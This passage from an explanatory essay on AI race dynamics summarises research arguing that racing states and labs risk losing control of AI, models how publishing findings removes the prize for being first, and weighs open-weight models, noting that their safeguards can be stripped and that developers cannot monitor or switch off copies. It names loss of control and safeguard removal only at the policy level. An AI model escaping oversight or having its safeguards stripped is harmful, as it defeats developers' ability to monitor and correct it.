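Governments have a similar problem. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state racing to build AI far more capable than people risks being overtaken, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI, which would defeat the purpose of winning. But AI is much harder to count than missiles, and measures of its capabilities are often wrong, so each state may fear that the other is pulling ahead and cut back on safety to keep up. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China is bent on such a race yet, and to avoid starting one, they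 want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through agreements.

### Removing the prize for being first

If the prize drives the race, one remedy is to make it impossible to get ahead. Gan finds that no lab could get ahead if every lab immediately published its findings about AI capability. Each discovery would then advance every lab's models equally, so each lab would bear all the danger its research added. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Having more labs, by contrast, makes each one race harder.

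Gan accepts that real companies fall short of this. They publish late, keep some research private, and cannot share findings at home without also helping foreign rivals.

Openness can also make AI systems harder to control. After the break-in, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence, and many of them urged the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM 5.2 supports their case. But Perrigo notes that people can sometimes strip the safeguards from such models. The developer also cannot monitor the copies that other people run, or switch them off if a dangerous fault is discovered after release.
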